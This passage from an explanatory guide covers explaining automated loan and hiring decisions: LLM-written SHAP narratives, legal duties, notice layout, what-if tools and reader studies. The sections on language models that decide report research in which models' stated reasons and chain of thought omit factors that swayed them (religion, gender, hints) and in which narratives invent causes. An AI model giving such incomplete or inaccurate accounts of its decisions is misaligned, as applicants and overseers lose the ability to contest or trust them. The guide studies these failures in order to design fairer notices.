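| Dropped factor | Missed payment: −10 points | The letter mentions only income and savings. | Yes, if it checks that every selected reason appears |
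| Invented cause | Missed payment: −10 points | "This suggests that you struggle to manage money." | No, because the figures contain no causes |

### Checking the text against the figures

In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) automated most of this check. One language model extracts the order, direction and value of each feature from the finished text, and an ordinary program compares them with the SHAP table. If they differ, the program lists the errors and a language model revises the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful texts fell from 30 in 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. The starting texts were the worst of four sets, so 30% is not a typical error rate.

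More elaborate editing did not help. When the program's list of errors included detailed instructions for fixing each one, 8 or 9 unfaithful texts remained. Adding a model to improve the flow of the prose made the order of importance less accurate on four of the five datasets.

The check also has gaps. He and Martens count a vague phrase as correct because it contains no number to compare, so "several missed payments" would pass, and so would an invented cause. A bank can avoid both problems by using fixed sentences with blanks for the figures, which is the better choice for a letter with only a few reasons. If it lets a language model write more freely, it should print the calculated figures next to the text so that the applicant can compare the two.

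Readers seem to like written explanations added to charts. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from seven AI systems, with and without explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers did not measure how well people actually understood the models. Higher trust is no benefit if the text is wrong, and plausible errors are hard to notice.

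A rewritten explanation can describe the procedure actually applied if the figures describe it accurately and the text matches them. The bank should not ask a language model to work out, without the figures, why a separate scoring model refused someone. When Geng and colleagues tried this, the language models named on average fewer than one of the four most important features out of 24. Showing them two worked examples helped, but the best result was still about two of the four.

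### When a language model decides

The loan rule has four inputs, and nothing else in the application can change the score. A language model that screens job applications takes the whole CV and the employer's instructions as input, so its answer may depend on a job title, the candidate's name, a spelling mistake or the wording of the instructions. An employer could divide the CV into features and measure the effect of each, but might leave out the one that affected the answer.

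The employer can instead prompt the model to explain its decision. Many models also write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Both the explanation and the chain of thought are model output, and either may omit something the decision depended on, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached that decision.

Researchers can find such omissions by changing one detail and running the model again. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this for seven models that decided on job interviews, loans and university places. A separate language model proposed details that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without. The researchers called an influence unstated if it met two conditions:

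- It changed significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other.
- The model cited it as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion instead of a majority one. Where the decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of its responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it refused one, treating the debt-to-income ratio as decisive, and approved the other, treating the same ratio as outweighed by other strengths. Five of the seven models tested favoured women for job interviews without citing gender. Two models approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the application had a formal tone, which could hurt applicants who write plainly or in a second language.

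The effects were small, and about a third had confidence intervals that included zero. Some edits may also have changed more than the intended detail, although the researchers discarded 42 per cent of the proposed details for this reason. Still, the results show that a sensible account of someone's finances does not prove that only finances affected the decision.

They also don't show whether religion affected an individual applicant's result. A lender could check by rerunning the application several times without the sentence about religion, using the same model version and instructions. Several runs are needed because a language model can give different answers to the same application. However, someone would first have to suspect that the sentence had affected the result.

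### How much the stated reasons are worth

Stated reasons still contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision about a similar person. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, including employees who might resign and patients who might have heart disease. Five other language models acted as observers. The researchers calculated

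gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanation was also more useful than one from another model that had given the same answer, which suggests it contains some information an outsider lacks.

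But about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its stated principle was to avoid active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

This is compatible with what Arcuschin and colleagues found. An explanation can correctly include debt as a factor and still omit a religious affiliation that changed the decision. Stated reasons are therefore a fair guide to the factors a model generally uses, but a poor basis for concluding that a factor had no influence.

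Other tests give less reason for confidence. On loan and other financial data, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared models' own accounts of their decisions with SHAP values calculated from those decisions. The two agreed on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction only slightly more than half the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models followed a hint in their instructions without mentioning it, or continued to write out reasoning long after their answer was fixed. The same review cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the task, which may not be the case when it rejects a CV.

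An employer can't simply look up how reliable the reasons its model gives are. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently.

If a language model rejects a candidate by itself, the employer can truthfully report which model it used, what instructions and documents it supplied, and what the output was, but not the principles the model applied to the candidate's CV. The Court of Justice does not accept complexity as an excuse for failing to explain a decision, so it is legally risky to present the model's stated reasons as the procedure actually applied.

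A safer design uses the language model only to extract facts about the candidate, such as two years' experience and no driving licence, and applies a written rule to those facts. The extraction may still contain mistakes, but the candidate can see and correct them. The employer loses some flexibility because the rule will miss strengths that nobody thought to include.

### Different explanations for different groups

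Popoola and Sheppard (2026) point out in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that a system can treat two groups equally in its decisions and still explain those decisions differently. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) looked for such differences in hiring, credit, medical and legal cases. Five language models each received 80 pairs of cases that differed only in what indicated the person's group, mainly the name. The instructions stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it.

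The two explanations in a pair differed by 30 words on average, and all eight measures of length, tone and style showed highly significant differences. But Veldanda tested the size of each difference regardless of its direction, and two texts are almost never exactly the same length. Any change of name could therefore produce such a result, even between two names from the same group.

Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men and contained more distinct points. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.6 fewer points than those for Christians, but that comparison used only 40 pairs. Explanations for racial minorities were 2 words shorter than those for white people, but the difference was not significant. Only 4 of the 25 directional comparisons were significant, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance. The study therefore offers some evidence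 that explanations were unequal, but it does not show a consistent pattern against minorities.

An employer's choice of model seems to matter more than the wording of the instructions. The average difference in length was 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Veldanda told the two models with the largest differences either to ignore personal characteristics or to explain equally fully for everyone. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone.

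Van den Bulck and colleagues examined the causes more closely by showing, hiding or swapping the person's group. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. This gap arose because more women had the short work experience that the model misdescribed, not because of gender itself, so hiding their gender would not have helped.

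In other cases the group label caused the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38 per cent of non-white law school applicants, but only 12 per cent of white ones, that race and gender had played no role. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10 per cent. The disclaimer took up part of a 250-word limit, so these applicants learned less about their own results. The researchers found significant differences between groups unless they both used the two most accurate models and hid the protected characteristics.

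EU law on explanations doesn't directly address such differences. Veldanda cites Article 13 of the AI Act as requiring justifications that let people contest decisions, but that article governs what providers must give deployers. Article 86 gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" but doesn't mention equality between groups. A person whose explanation has too little detail to be meaningful can still rely on Article 86, whether or not anyone else received a better explanation. If the explanations differ by race or gender, that person may also have a claim under equality law.

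### Chatbots that answer follow-up questions

An applicant may have questions that a letter doesn't answer, and a chatbot could let her ask them. She might want to know who reported the missed payment, or whether another 2,000 euros in savings would have been enough. The first answer is in the bank's records. To answer the second, the chatbot has to run the scoring rule with the new savings figure. The rule returns 18, so the chatbot has to report that the bank would still have refused the loan. TalkToModel, an earlier research system, connects a conversation to the underlying model and data in this way.

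A chatbot that answers from the language model alone is much less reliable, even about that model's own decisions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven language models predict incomes, house prices and heart disease, then asked each what would have changed its prediction. The researchers had already collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of input values, so they knew the right answer.

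The models usually suggested a change that worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always suggested changes that altered the prediction, but on the heart disease data they overshot the smallest sufficient change by half the width of the dataset on average. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models tended to suggest changes that were too small. On the income data, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent.

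In the loan case, such a chatbot might tell the applicant to save 50,000 euros, which would discourage her needlessly, or 4,000, which would leave her at 16 points. If a language model made the original decision, the chatbot would have to check its suggestion by submitting the changed application to that model in a new conversation. Mayne and colleagues tested suggestions this way because the earlier prediction could otherwise influence the new one.

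The chatbot also needs a way to indicate that information is missing. If a loan officer recorded no reason for a refusal, a language model can easily invent a convincing one, and the applicant would be unable to tell that it was invented. The bank should restrict the chatbot's answers to recorded facts and fresh calculations, refer other questions to staff, and keep a record of the conversation in case the applicant later disputes those answers.

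Even a reliable chatbot should only supplement a full letter because, as Truss and colleagues note, conversational systems depend on people knowing what to ask.

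## Designing the notice and the screen

The bank in the invented loan case now has to turn its records, its main reason and a counterfactual into an explanation the applicant can read. EU law requires the explanation to be clear, concise and easy to access, but the bank chooses the order, layout and tone, and it may prefer a letter that attracts few replies.

The most detailed public guidance on these choices is *Explaining decisions made with AI*, from the UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), until recently the UK's data protection authority, wrote it with The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, the ICO describes it as good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed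 UK data protection law.

On 31 March 2026 the ICO (2026) opened a consultation on separate draft guidance about decisions that software makes alone. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer, and a statutory code will probably not take effect before 2027. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) records that a new body, the Information Commission, replaced the ICO on 30 September. On 13 November the Information Commission (2026) still called its work on automated decisions "forthcoming". Designers can use the older guidance for ideas about presentation and the draft as a sign of what the UK regulator expects, but neither is a binding code.

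### When to explain

EU law often lets the bank wait to explain a decision until the applicant asks, but the UK draft is stricter. In *What rights do people have?* (2026), the ICO lists three times to give information: when an organisation collects personal data, when the person asks for it, and when the organisation makes an automated decision. In the third case, the organisation has to explain the decision without being asked. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), repeating the privacy notice is not enough, because the person needs to know what happened in her own case.

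It is better to give the explanation with the decision, even where the law doesn't require it. An applicant who has to ask may wait a month for a reply, and by then someone else may have bought the car she wanted. She also has to know that there is something to ask about. The extra cost to the bank is small when software decides alone, because the bank can calculate the reasons together with the score. The case for delaying the explanation, like the case for secrecy, is strongest in fraud detection.

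Some information is more useful before the decision. In *Task 6*, a chapter of the older guidance, the ICO suggests that some lenders could simulate the result in advance and show applicants which factors matter. If the loan applicant saw the missed payment at this stage, she could dispute it before the bank refused her. In a smaller example from the draft, an online retailer tells customers at sign-up that it will use their purchase history and a credit check to decide whether to offer credit. Later, it shows a short message whenever it is about to use particular purchases to calculate their terms.

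### Choosing the channel

The ICO recommends giving advance information on the same platform as the eventual decision, so that people find everything in one place. Someone who applied for a bank product in an app will probably look there first. But applicants also need a copy they can keep, because the bank may close the account page of someone who never became a customer.

The reply channel matters as much. If the bank emails its refusal from a no-reply address, the applicant has to find another way to respond. The ICO advises organisations to treat an explanation as the start of a conversation and to let people discuss the decision with a competent member of staff. A phone number on the first page, answered by someone who can open the applicant's file, supports that conversation better than a well-designed help centre.

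### What comes first

The older UK guidance divides explanations into six types. Each can cover the process (how the organisation built and supervises its system) or the outcome (what happened in one case). ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* accepts that people may not need all six. The table applies the six types to the loan case, and the last column is a proposal for where the bank should put each one.

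| Type | In the loan case | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | One missed payment was the main reason | First screen |
| Data | A credit agency reported the payment; the other three entries came from her application | Source of the main reason on the first screen, the rest on the second |
| Responsibility | Software decided alone; a named team reviews decisions | First screen |
| Impact | The bank will not lend to her on this application | First screen |
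| Fairness | How the bank compares results for similar applicants and different groups | Third screen |
| Safety and performance | How often the score predicts repayment wrongly | Third screen |

Banks are most tempted to advertise in the last two types. "We regularly test our system for bias" may be true, but at the top of a refusal it reassures the applicant before she knows what she might object to. She should still be able to reach the test results, because someone who suspects discrimination will look for them.

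The order of information also depends on urgency. If an employer will fill a job within a week, the candidate needs the deadline for requesting a review before she needs the reasons for the decision.

The first screen should give only the reasons needed to explain the result. In the loan case, the missed payment is enough. If two features had contributed equally, the bank would have to name both.

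### Layers of detail

The applicant may still want the other three factors. Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, argue that no fixed explanation of a complex system can suit everyone, because a short one omits something that some reader needs and a complete one makes it hard to find. They compare the complete explanation to the footage from a bank's surveillance camera, which runs to hundreds of hours although an investigator needs only the three seconds that show a suspect. Nobody can select those seconds in advance, because only the investigator knows what the search is for. They therefore want readers to explore the information and assemble the explanation that suits them.

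The comparison supports layering, but a refused applicant has less experience of searching than a detective and may not suspect the missed payment until someone mentions it. The bank therefore has to choose a good first screen for her and can leave only the rest for her to explore. A sensible test of that screen is whether someone who reads nothing else would take a wrong step. An applicant who doesn't learn that the record of the missed payment came from an agency might search her own bank statements for it, so the source belongs on the first screen. The exact points for her income can go on a later one.

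Layering also helps when the law entitles someone to a large amount of data. BDK Advokati's *Key points from EDPB's guidelines on the right of access* gives the example of personal data spread across hundreds of pages of log files. The controller should then use layers or add a document that explains the raw data in plain terms. The applicant can start with the easier version and still get the full file.

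### Wording the reason

A good reason gives the applicant details she can check, such as the amount, creditor, date and source in "One payment of 45 euros to a phone company, due on 3 March and reported as missed by Agency X". The bank's database might record the missed payment as "DELINQ_12M = 1", and a designer might translate this as "recent payment behaviour", but neither gives her those details. In its loan example, the ICO also wants the bank to state the period its data covered. Without the period, the applicant cannot tell whether a debt she paid off years ago still counts.

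Features that the system infers need more explanation than facts do. The ICO gives the example of fraud software that calculates how much a person's transactions differ from other people's. A bank that calls this difference "unusual activity" should also explain which transactions it compared, and with whose, as far as it can without helping fraudsters.

The wording should also separate what the bank knows from what it doesn't. "Several factors may have contributed to this decision" expresses doubt about something the bank has already calculated. "We have not checked whether this payment was really missed" describes a real uncertainty that the applicant can resolve. If the score is a probability of repayment, the letter should present it as an estimate based on other borrowers, not a finding that she would default.

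This also helps to avoid blame. "Agency X reported a missed payment" is accurate even if the entry belongs to someone else. "You failed to pay your phone bill" is an accusation, and it would be false in that case.

False promises in a notice usually concern future decisions. The bank can say for certain that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment, because it can run the old rule again. But it may be unable to keep a promise such as "You will qualify once you have saved 6,000 euros."

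Finally, the letter should describe the human's part precisely. The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which takes place before a decision, from human intervention, which is a review the person requests afterwards. "Our team has reviewed your application" could mean either, or that an employee pressed "send". These sentences fit different situations:

- "Our software made this decision. No employee looked at your application."
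- "An employee sent you this decision but had no power to change it."
- "A loan officer refused your application. The officer had seen your score of 14 but was free to approve the loan, and refused it because the house seemed overpriced."

### Sentences, tables and charts

Sentences are best for the main reason and for anything the applicant has to do. They work on paper, over the phone and in a screen reader, the software that reads text aloud to blind people. A table is better for showing a calculation because the applicant can check each value and add up the column. If a paragraph gives four values, four point totals and a cut-off, she has to sort them herself.

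Charts show clearly how close an applicant came to a threshold, for example with a bar that ends at 14 and a line at 20. A chart of each feature's contribution is riskier, because the same income can appear as a long bar pointing up or a short one pointing down, depending on the baseline. The designer has to state the baseline next to the chart, in words such as "compared with people who narrowly qualified".

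### What-if tools

A what-if tool lets the applicant change her data and see the new result. Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023) built one, *GAM Coach*, for generalised additive models, in which a separate curve sets the points for each feature. Some of the models in the paper also give points for pairs of features.

The applicant first sees five plans that would each have led to approval. Each plan has a list of cards below it, one per feature, which at first show only the feature's name and values. Opening a card reveals a chart of other people's values and a slider that immediately changes her score when she moves it.

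Applicants can also set their own preferences. In the researchers' invented example, Eve asks to borrow 15,000 dollars, and the tool's first plan is for her to borrow only 9,000 dollars and make two other changes. Eve wants at least 12,000 dollars, is about to move into a flat she has bought, and prefers to change no more than two things. She enters these preferences, and the tool finds a plan in which she borrows about 200 dollars less than she asked for and changes her housing status to "mortgage".

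To find such plans, the software divides each feature's values into ranges and solves this problem, shown here without the pairs:

minimise Σ d(i, b) × v(i, b), subject to Σ g(i, b) × v(i, b) ≥ gap

The gap is the number of points the person lacks. v(i, b) is 1 if the plan moves feature i into range b and 0 if not, and each feature can move at most once. d is the distance of that move, and g is the number of points it gains. Eve's minimum loan rules out some ranges, and her limit of two changes adds a constraint. When someone rates how hard a feature is to change, the software multiplies its distances by a number from 0.1 for "very easy" to 10 for "very hard". A rating of "impossible" excludes the feature.

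The loan applicant is 6 points short, and the nearest way to gain them is to save an extra 3,000 euros, at a distance of 1.0. If she marks savings as "hard", that distance doubles to 2.0, and the first plan becomes earning 12,000 euros more, at a distance of 1.2. This solves part of the privacy problem that Barocas and colleagues described, because the bank learns that saving is hard for her but not why.

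Wang and colleagues tested the tool with 41 online workers, who preferred personalised plans to generic ones in an invented lending task. The design works less well for people whose data is wrong, because it lists the features a plan would change first, then those the user has adjusted, then everything else. In the loan case, savings would be at the top and the missed payment would be on a closed card further down. A bank that adopts such a tool should put the main reason for the refusal above the plans, with a link for disputing it.

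Another problem with the sliders is that the applicant could increase her income without seeing that a new job would reset her years of employment. A designer could borrow from Günther and colleagues' explanation cards by shading the range within which a change works, and add a warning about linked features.

GAM Coach runs entirely in the user's browser, so an applicant can test what would happen if she lost her job without the bank seeing it. However, the bank has to send its model to her computer. If the bank runs the model on its own servers instead, it can keep the model private, but it can also see what she tries. It should therefore promise not to store her experiments or use them in a later decision.

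When the applicant finds a plan she likes, the tool can produce a receipt with the time, her original data, the plan and a digital fingerprint of the model. The bank signs the receipt with a private cryptographic key, so she can later prove what the bank told her. The receipt obliges the bank to lend only if it also contains a promise to do so.

### Reading level, language, disability and paper

Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required information in consumer banking services to be no more complex than level B2, the upper-intermediate level on the European scale for language learners. Many applicants read below that level. Short sentences and common words help, but readability software cannot judge the content and would easily pass a sentence such as "You did not meet our needs". The ICO advises organisations to assess whether their information may confuse people, and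 to write versions for children when a decision, such as one about a school place, concerns them.

Translators should translate the bank's standard sentences and check each one once, instead of running every finished letter through software. Even a comma can cause an error, because German uses it to mark decimals and a reader may take "6,000 euros" for six euros. The translated letter should also keep the agency's original term for the missed payment, because the applicant will have to quote it when she disputes the entry.

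A disabled applicant may need large print, a phone call or more time, and the ICO reminds organisations that UK equality law requires them to make reasonable adjustments. Interactive tools need particular care. In GAM Coach, users have to move the mouse over a feature's name to see its definition, which they can't do on most phones, and sliders are hard to use with a tremor. A bank can show the definitions on the page and add a box for typing the number. It also shouldn't rely on red and green alone to show which features helped.

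A paper notice can't have expanding sections, so each layer goes on its own page. The first page gives the result, the main reason and the ways to respond, and the second gives the full calculation. The notice can include a web address or QR code, but people must be able to manage without it, since some receive paper precisely because they don't use the internet. The bank should enclose a reply form and count any deadline from the day the letter arrives.

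Some people act through a relative, a lawyer or a debt adviser. The EU's consumer credit directive requires member states to ensure that independent debt advice is available to people struggling with repayments, according to a summary by the European Parliament. An adviser usually wants all the layers of the explanation in one file, with a reference number. If the explanation is available only through the applicant's login, she has to share her password or read the details out over the phone, which a short authorisation form would avoid.

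### Notices that comply in form only

A bank can include everything the law requires and still make the explanation useless, for example by hiding it. Suppose the refusal screen has a large button for "other offers" and a small link to "legal information", which leads to a privacy policy, then a help page, then a form for requesting a review. All the information is accessible, but an applicant needs one click to buy something else and four to challenge the decision. Designers can count these clicks and should make sure that challenging the decision takes no more of them than buying another product.

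People cannot dispute a reason as vague as "your overall profile". Too much detail can also hide the reason. A bank could claim to have been completely open after sending 40 pages of feature values, with the decisive missed payment on page 23.

The friendly message "Don't worry, lots of people improve their score in a few easy steps!" assumes that the decision was right and that the applicant is the one who has to change. It is harder to object to than a plain refusal because it sounds kinder. A friendly tone does no harm if the letter also uses it for the appeal, as in "If you think we got this wrong, please tell us."

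A low number of reviews could mean that applicants accept a bank's decisions, but it could equally mean that the link for requesting a review is hidden. The bank can learn more from how often reviewers change the result. The ICO advises organisations to monitor this because frequent changes may indicate a problem with the system.

### Putting the remedy beside the reason

Most refusal letters list all the applicant's rights in one paragraph at the end, and she has to work out which one fits her problem. This is easier for her if the letter explains each right alongside the statement it concerns.

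| What the applicant may think | Where the remedy belongs | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| "That missed payment isn't mine." | Beside the entry, with the agency's name | The bank checks the entry with the agency and, if it is wrong, applies the original rule to the corrected data |
| "It is mine, but I was in hospital." | Directly below the main reason | An employee with the power to approve the loan considers the application and her evidence |
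| "They still haven't explained this." | At the end of the first page | She complains to the data protection authority |

The applicant should not have to pick the correct legal category. The ICO notes that people who challenge a decision may use their rights to comment, obtain human review and contest the decision at the same time. One form with an open text box can cover all three rights, and the bank can sort the replies.

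The offer of a review should also be specific. The ICO says the organisation should explain how long the review will take, what the reviewer will consider and how it will present the new decision. The UK draft sets a limit of one month, with up to two more for complex cases. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, EU lenders that use automated processing to assess consumers must also tell them about their rights under the consumer credit directive.

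For high-risk AI systems, BEUC wants EU guidelines to set out a two-step process in which consumers first request an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, then complain to a market surveillance authority if the answer suggests a breach. This order helps most people, but designers should not make it mandatory. Article 85 doesn't require anyone to request an explanation before complaining, so designers should show the authority's address from the start.

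### A poor notice and a better one

Suppose software alone refused the consumer loan. A poor notice might read:

> Thank you for choosing us! Unfortunately, our advanced AI system was unable to approve your application at this time. Various factors relating to your credit profile may have contributed to this outcome. Don't worry: many customers improve their score in a few easy steps and are approved next time! In the meantime, discover our other offers. For information about how we use data, see our privacy policy.

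A better first page, with invented details for the missed payment, could read:

> **We have refused your loan application (reference 4471).** Our software made this decision, and no employee looked at your application. The main reason is that Agency X, a credit agency, reported that you missed a payment of 45 euros to a phone company, due on 3 March. We have not checked whether this is correct. Without this entry, we would have approved the loan. **If you think the entry is wrong**, you can tell us, and we will check it with Agency X. If it is wrong, we will correct it and decide again under the same rules. **If the entry is right but there is something we should know**, you can ask for a review. An employee who can approve the loan will look at your application and anything you send us, and we will give you an answer and our reasons within one month. You can call us, write to us or use the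 enclosed form, or a debt adviser or anyone else you choose can do this for you. You can also complain to the data protection authority at any time, at the address below. We can send this letter in large print or in another language. The next page shows how we calculated your result.

The second page contains the calculation:

| What we used | Where it came from | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 32,000 euros a year | Your application | +16 |
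| Savings of 3,000 euros | Your application | +6 |
| One missed payment | Agency X | −10 |
| Two years in your current job | Your application | +2 |
| **Your score** | | **14** |
| **Score needed** | | **20** |

Below it, the bank adds: "If the record of the missed payment is correct, savings of 7,000 euros would have given you a score of 22, with everything else unchanged. We may change our rules, so this is not a promise of a loan."

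| Poor notice | Better notice | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system "was unable to approve" | "We have refused" and "Our software made this decision" | The bank chose the rule and the cut-off, so it takes responsibility and describes the software's part |
| "Various factors" that "may have contributed" | One missed payment with amount, date and source | The applicant can check it, and the bank has no real doubt about what counted |
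| No mention of possible errors | "We have not checked whether this is correct" | The letter doesn't accuse her of something she may not have done |
| No information about how close she came | "Without this entry, we would have approved the loan" | She learns that one correction would change the result |
| "A few easy steps" and approval "next time" | A savings figure with a warning that the rules may change | The advice is specific and promises nothing; the 2 spare points allow for a small fall in income |
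| "Discover our other offers" | Correction and review directly below the reason | The first action on offer concerns her application, not another sale |
| A link to the privacy policy | The full calculation on the next page | A general policy cannot explain her score |
| No way to reply | Phone, post, a form, help from an adviser and the authority's address | She can respond without internet access or legal knowledge |

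Some conflicts remain even in the better notice:

- Brevity conflicts with completeness. The first page names one factor out of four. The Bayreuth court's standard would require the weights on the second page, but the bank cannot make her turn over.
- A bank that wants to keep its formula secret would have to leave the points out of the table, and the applicant could then check less.
- Naming the creditor helps her find a mistake, but it also reveals a debt to anyone else who opens the letter.
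- An immediate letter can use only what the bank has already recorded. An employee could write one that fits her circumstances better, but she would have to wait for it.
- An easy review route attracts requests that have no chance of success. If the bank warns people about poor prospects, it will also discourage some who would have won.
- "Missed payment" is easier to understand than the agency's technical term, but she may need that term to get the entry corrected.

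## What readers understand and do

The better notice in the invented loan case looks clearer than the poor one, but only testing it on readers can show whether the applicant would understand it, spot a false entry and reply. Most of the experiments below paid people to read about decisions on invented people. Some tested participants' understanding, others asked for their opinions, and the two kinds of result often conflict.

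### Predicting and restating a decision

One test of understanding is to take the explanation away and ask people to predict the system's next decisions. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) did this with 127 online participants and a simulated app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants first predicted the app's answers for 40 people and saw the correct answer each time. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A third group saw only the correct answer. Everyone then predicted 40 new cases without help.

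Over both rounds, the counterfactual group was right 63.6 per cent of the time, the causal group 61.4 per cent and the third group 59.0 per cent. Only the difference between the counterfactual group and the third group was statistically significant, at about two more correct answers in 40. Practice helped participants with features that had two possible values, such as a full or empty stomach, but not with amounts such as body weight. The loan applicant may therefore find "without the missed payment" easier to understand than "with savings of 7,000 euros".

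In *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, Celar (2023) compared counterfactual and causal explanations in four experiments with 731 people, using drink-driving and the less familiar subject of chemical safety. In two of the experiments, participants made their own decisions instead of predicting the system's. They decided more accurately with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, but only when the AI system was right. This seriously limits the benefit for someone who needs an explanation because the system was wrong.

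A refused applicant has to work out from one letter what happened to her and what she cannot learn from it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested this with 316 online participants, who read about people asking for a higher credit card limit. Some participants saw a feature attribution for each person, and others saw curves showing how the person's score would change if one feature changed. They then answered ten questions about two new applicants. Every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the correct answer to six of them.

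People who received only the attribution and a brief note got 67.6 per cent of the answerable questions right, but only 28.7 per cent of the unanswerable ones. Those given the curves got 16.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions right. In earlier interviews with nine people, four wrongly assumed that a feature's negative contribution showed which way to change it, and seven mistook the features in a counterfactual for the most important reasons for the original result. So an applicant who reads only that more savings would have got her the loan will probably conclude that low savings were the main problem.

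More information did not reliably correct these mistakes. When Xuan and colleagues showed the nine interviewees three explanations side by side, the interviewees tended to stick with a favourite and read the others as confirming it. A bank therefore can't rely on its second page to correct a misunderstanding caused by the first.

A chatbot worked better. One version told online participants when the explanation could not answer their question, and a second version also gave them an explanation that could. In a later test without the chatbot, participants who had used the first version got 49.7 per cent of the unanswerable attribution questions right, and those who had used the second got 65.7 per cent. Both groups also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not just learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. But they had to ask the chatbot at least five questions about each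 of two people, which few recipients of a refusal letter would do.

### Feeling informed and being informed

People can feel that they understand a decision without being able to say anything correct about it. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a simulated nutrition app with real explanations, empty ones or none. A typical empty explanation was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Eight of the ten people who read the empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of the ten who read real explanations and two of the ten who got none. The groups were too small for the difference between eight and six to mean much.

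Better understanding can also come with lower ratings. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people who had used the chatbot that only pointed out an attribution's limits understood the attribution better than people without a chatbot, but rated it as less detailed, presumably because they had noticed how much was missing. A bank that chose between letters by customer satisfaction might reject the one that informs people best.

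Warren and colleagues similarly found that participants were clearly more satisfied with counterfactual than with causal explanations, although the two groups' predictions were about equally accurate. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found the reverse preference in a loan task, where understanding of the explanations was lower with counterfactuals than with lists of features. These results don't show which type a bank should use, because readers' opinions depend on the task and may not match what they know.

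The two things therefore need separate questions:

- **Feeling informed:** "How well do you understand why the bank refused the loan?" (from 1, not at all, to 7, completely)
- **Being informed:** "If the missed payment had not been on file, what would the bank have decided?" (approve, refuse, or the letter does not say)

A bank can ask applicants to rate how well they understand an explanation, which has no correct answer, and then ask a question about the decision that it can check against its scoring rule. The rating should come first, since a difficult question may shake a reader's confidence. Both are worth asking because an applicant who feels uninformed can phone the bank, but one who wrongly believes she understands has no reason to call.

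Recent studies often ask people only for their opinions. Truss and colleagues measured perceived understanding, and *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) asked people which of two messages from a bank would be more useful to a customer. Tests can show differences between explanations that opinions might miss. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people learning to solve chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after informative explanations than after empty ones.

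### Noticing a wrong entry or an unfair rule

An applicant can recognise a missed payment recorded by mistake because she knows whether she paid the bill. Participants in most of these experiments read about an invented borrower and cannot check the record this way, so the results provide little evidence about whether real applicants would catch mistakes in their own files.

Evidence from related tasks is discouraging. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) reports that explanations listing features changed how fair people thought an AI system was, but did not help them tell its correct recommendations from its wrong ones. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who saw a system's rules felt they understood it better, but predicted its output no more accurately than people without explanations.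 Those who saw the rules also tended to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong.

People seem better at objecting to a rule once they can see it. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), 19 people in a British city thought aloud about invented refusals of things such as loans, promotions and car insurance. One participant objected to the use of personal characteristics: "You don't choose where you're born, you don't choose your gender." Another accepted that existing debts were relevant to a loan but thought that deducting seven points for them was disproportionate. That person could criticise the weight only because the explanation disclosed it, which is a practical argument for the points table on the second page of the loan notice.

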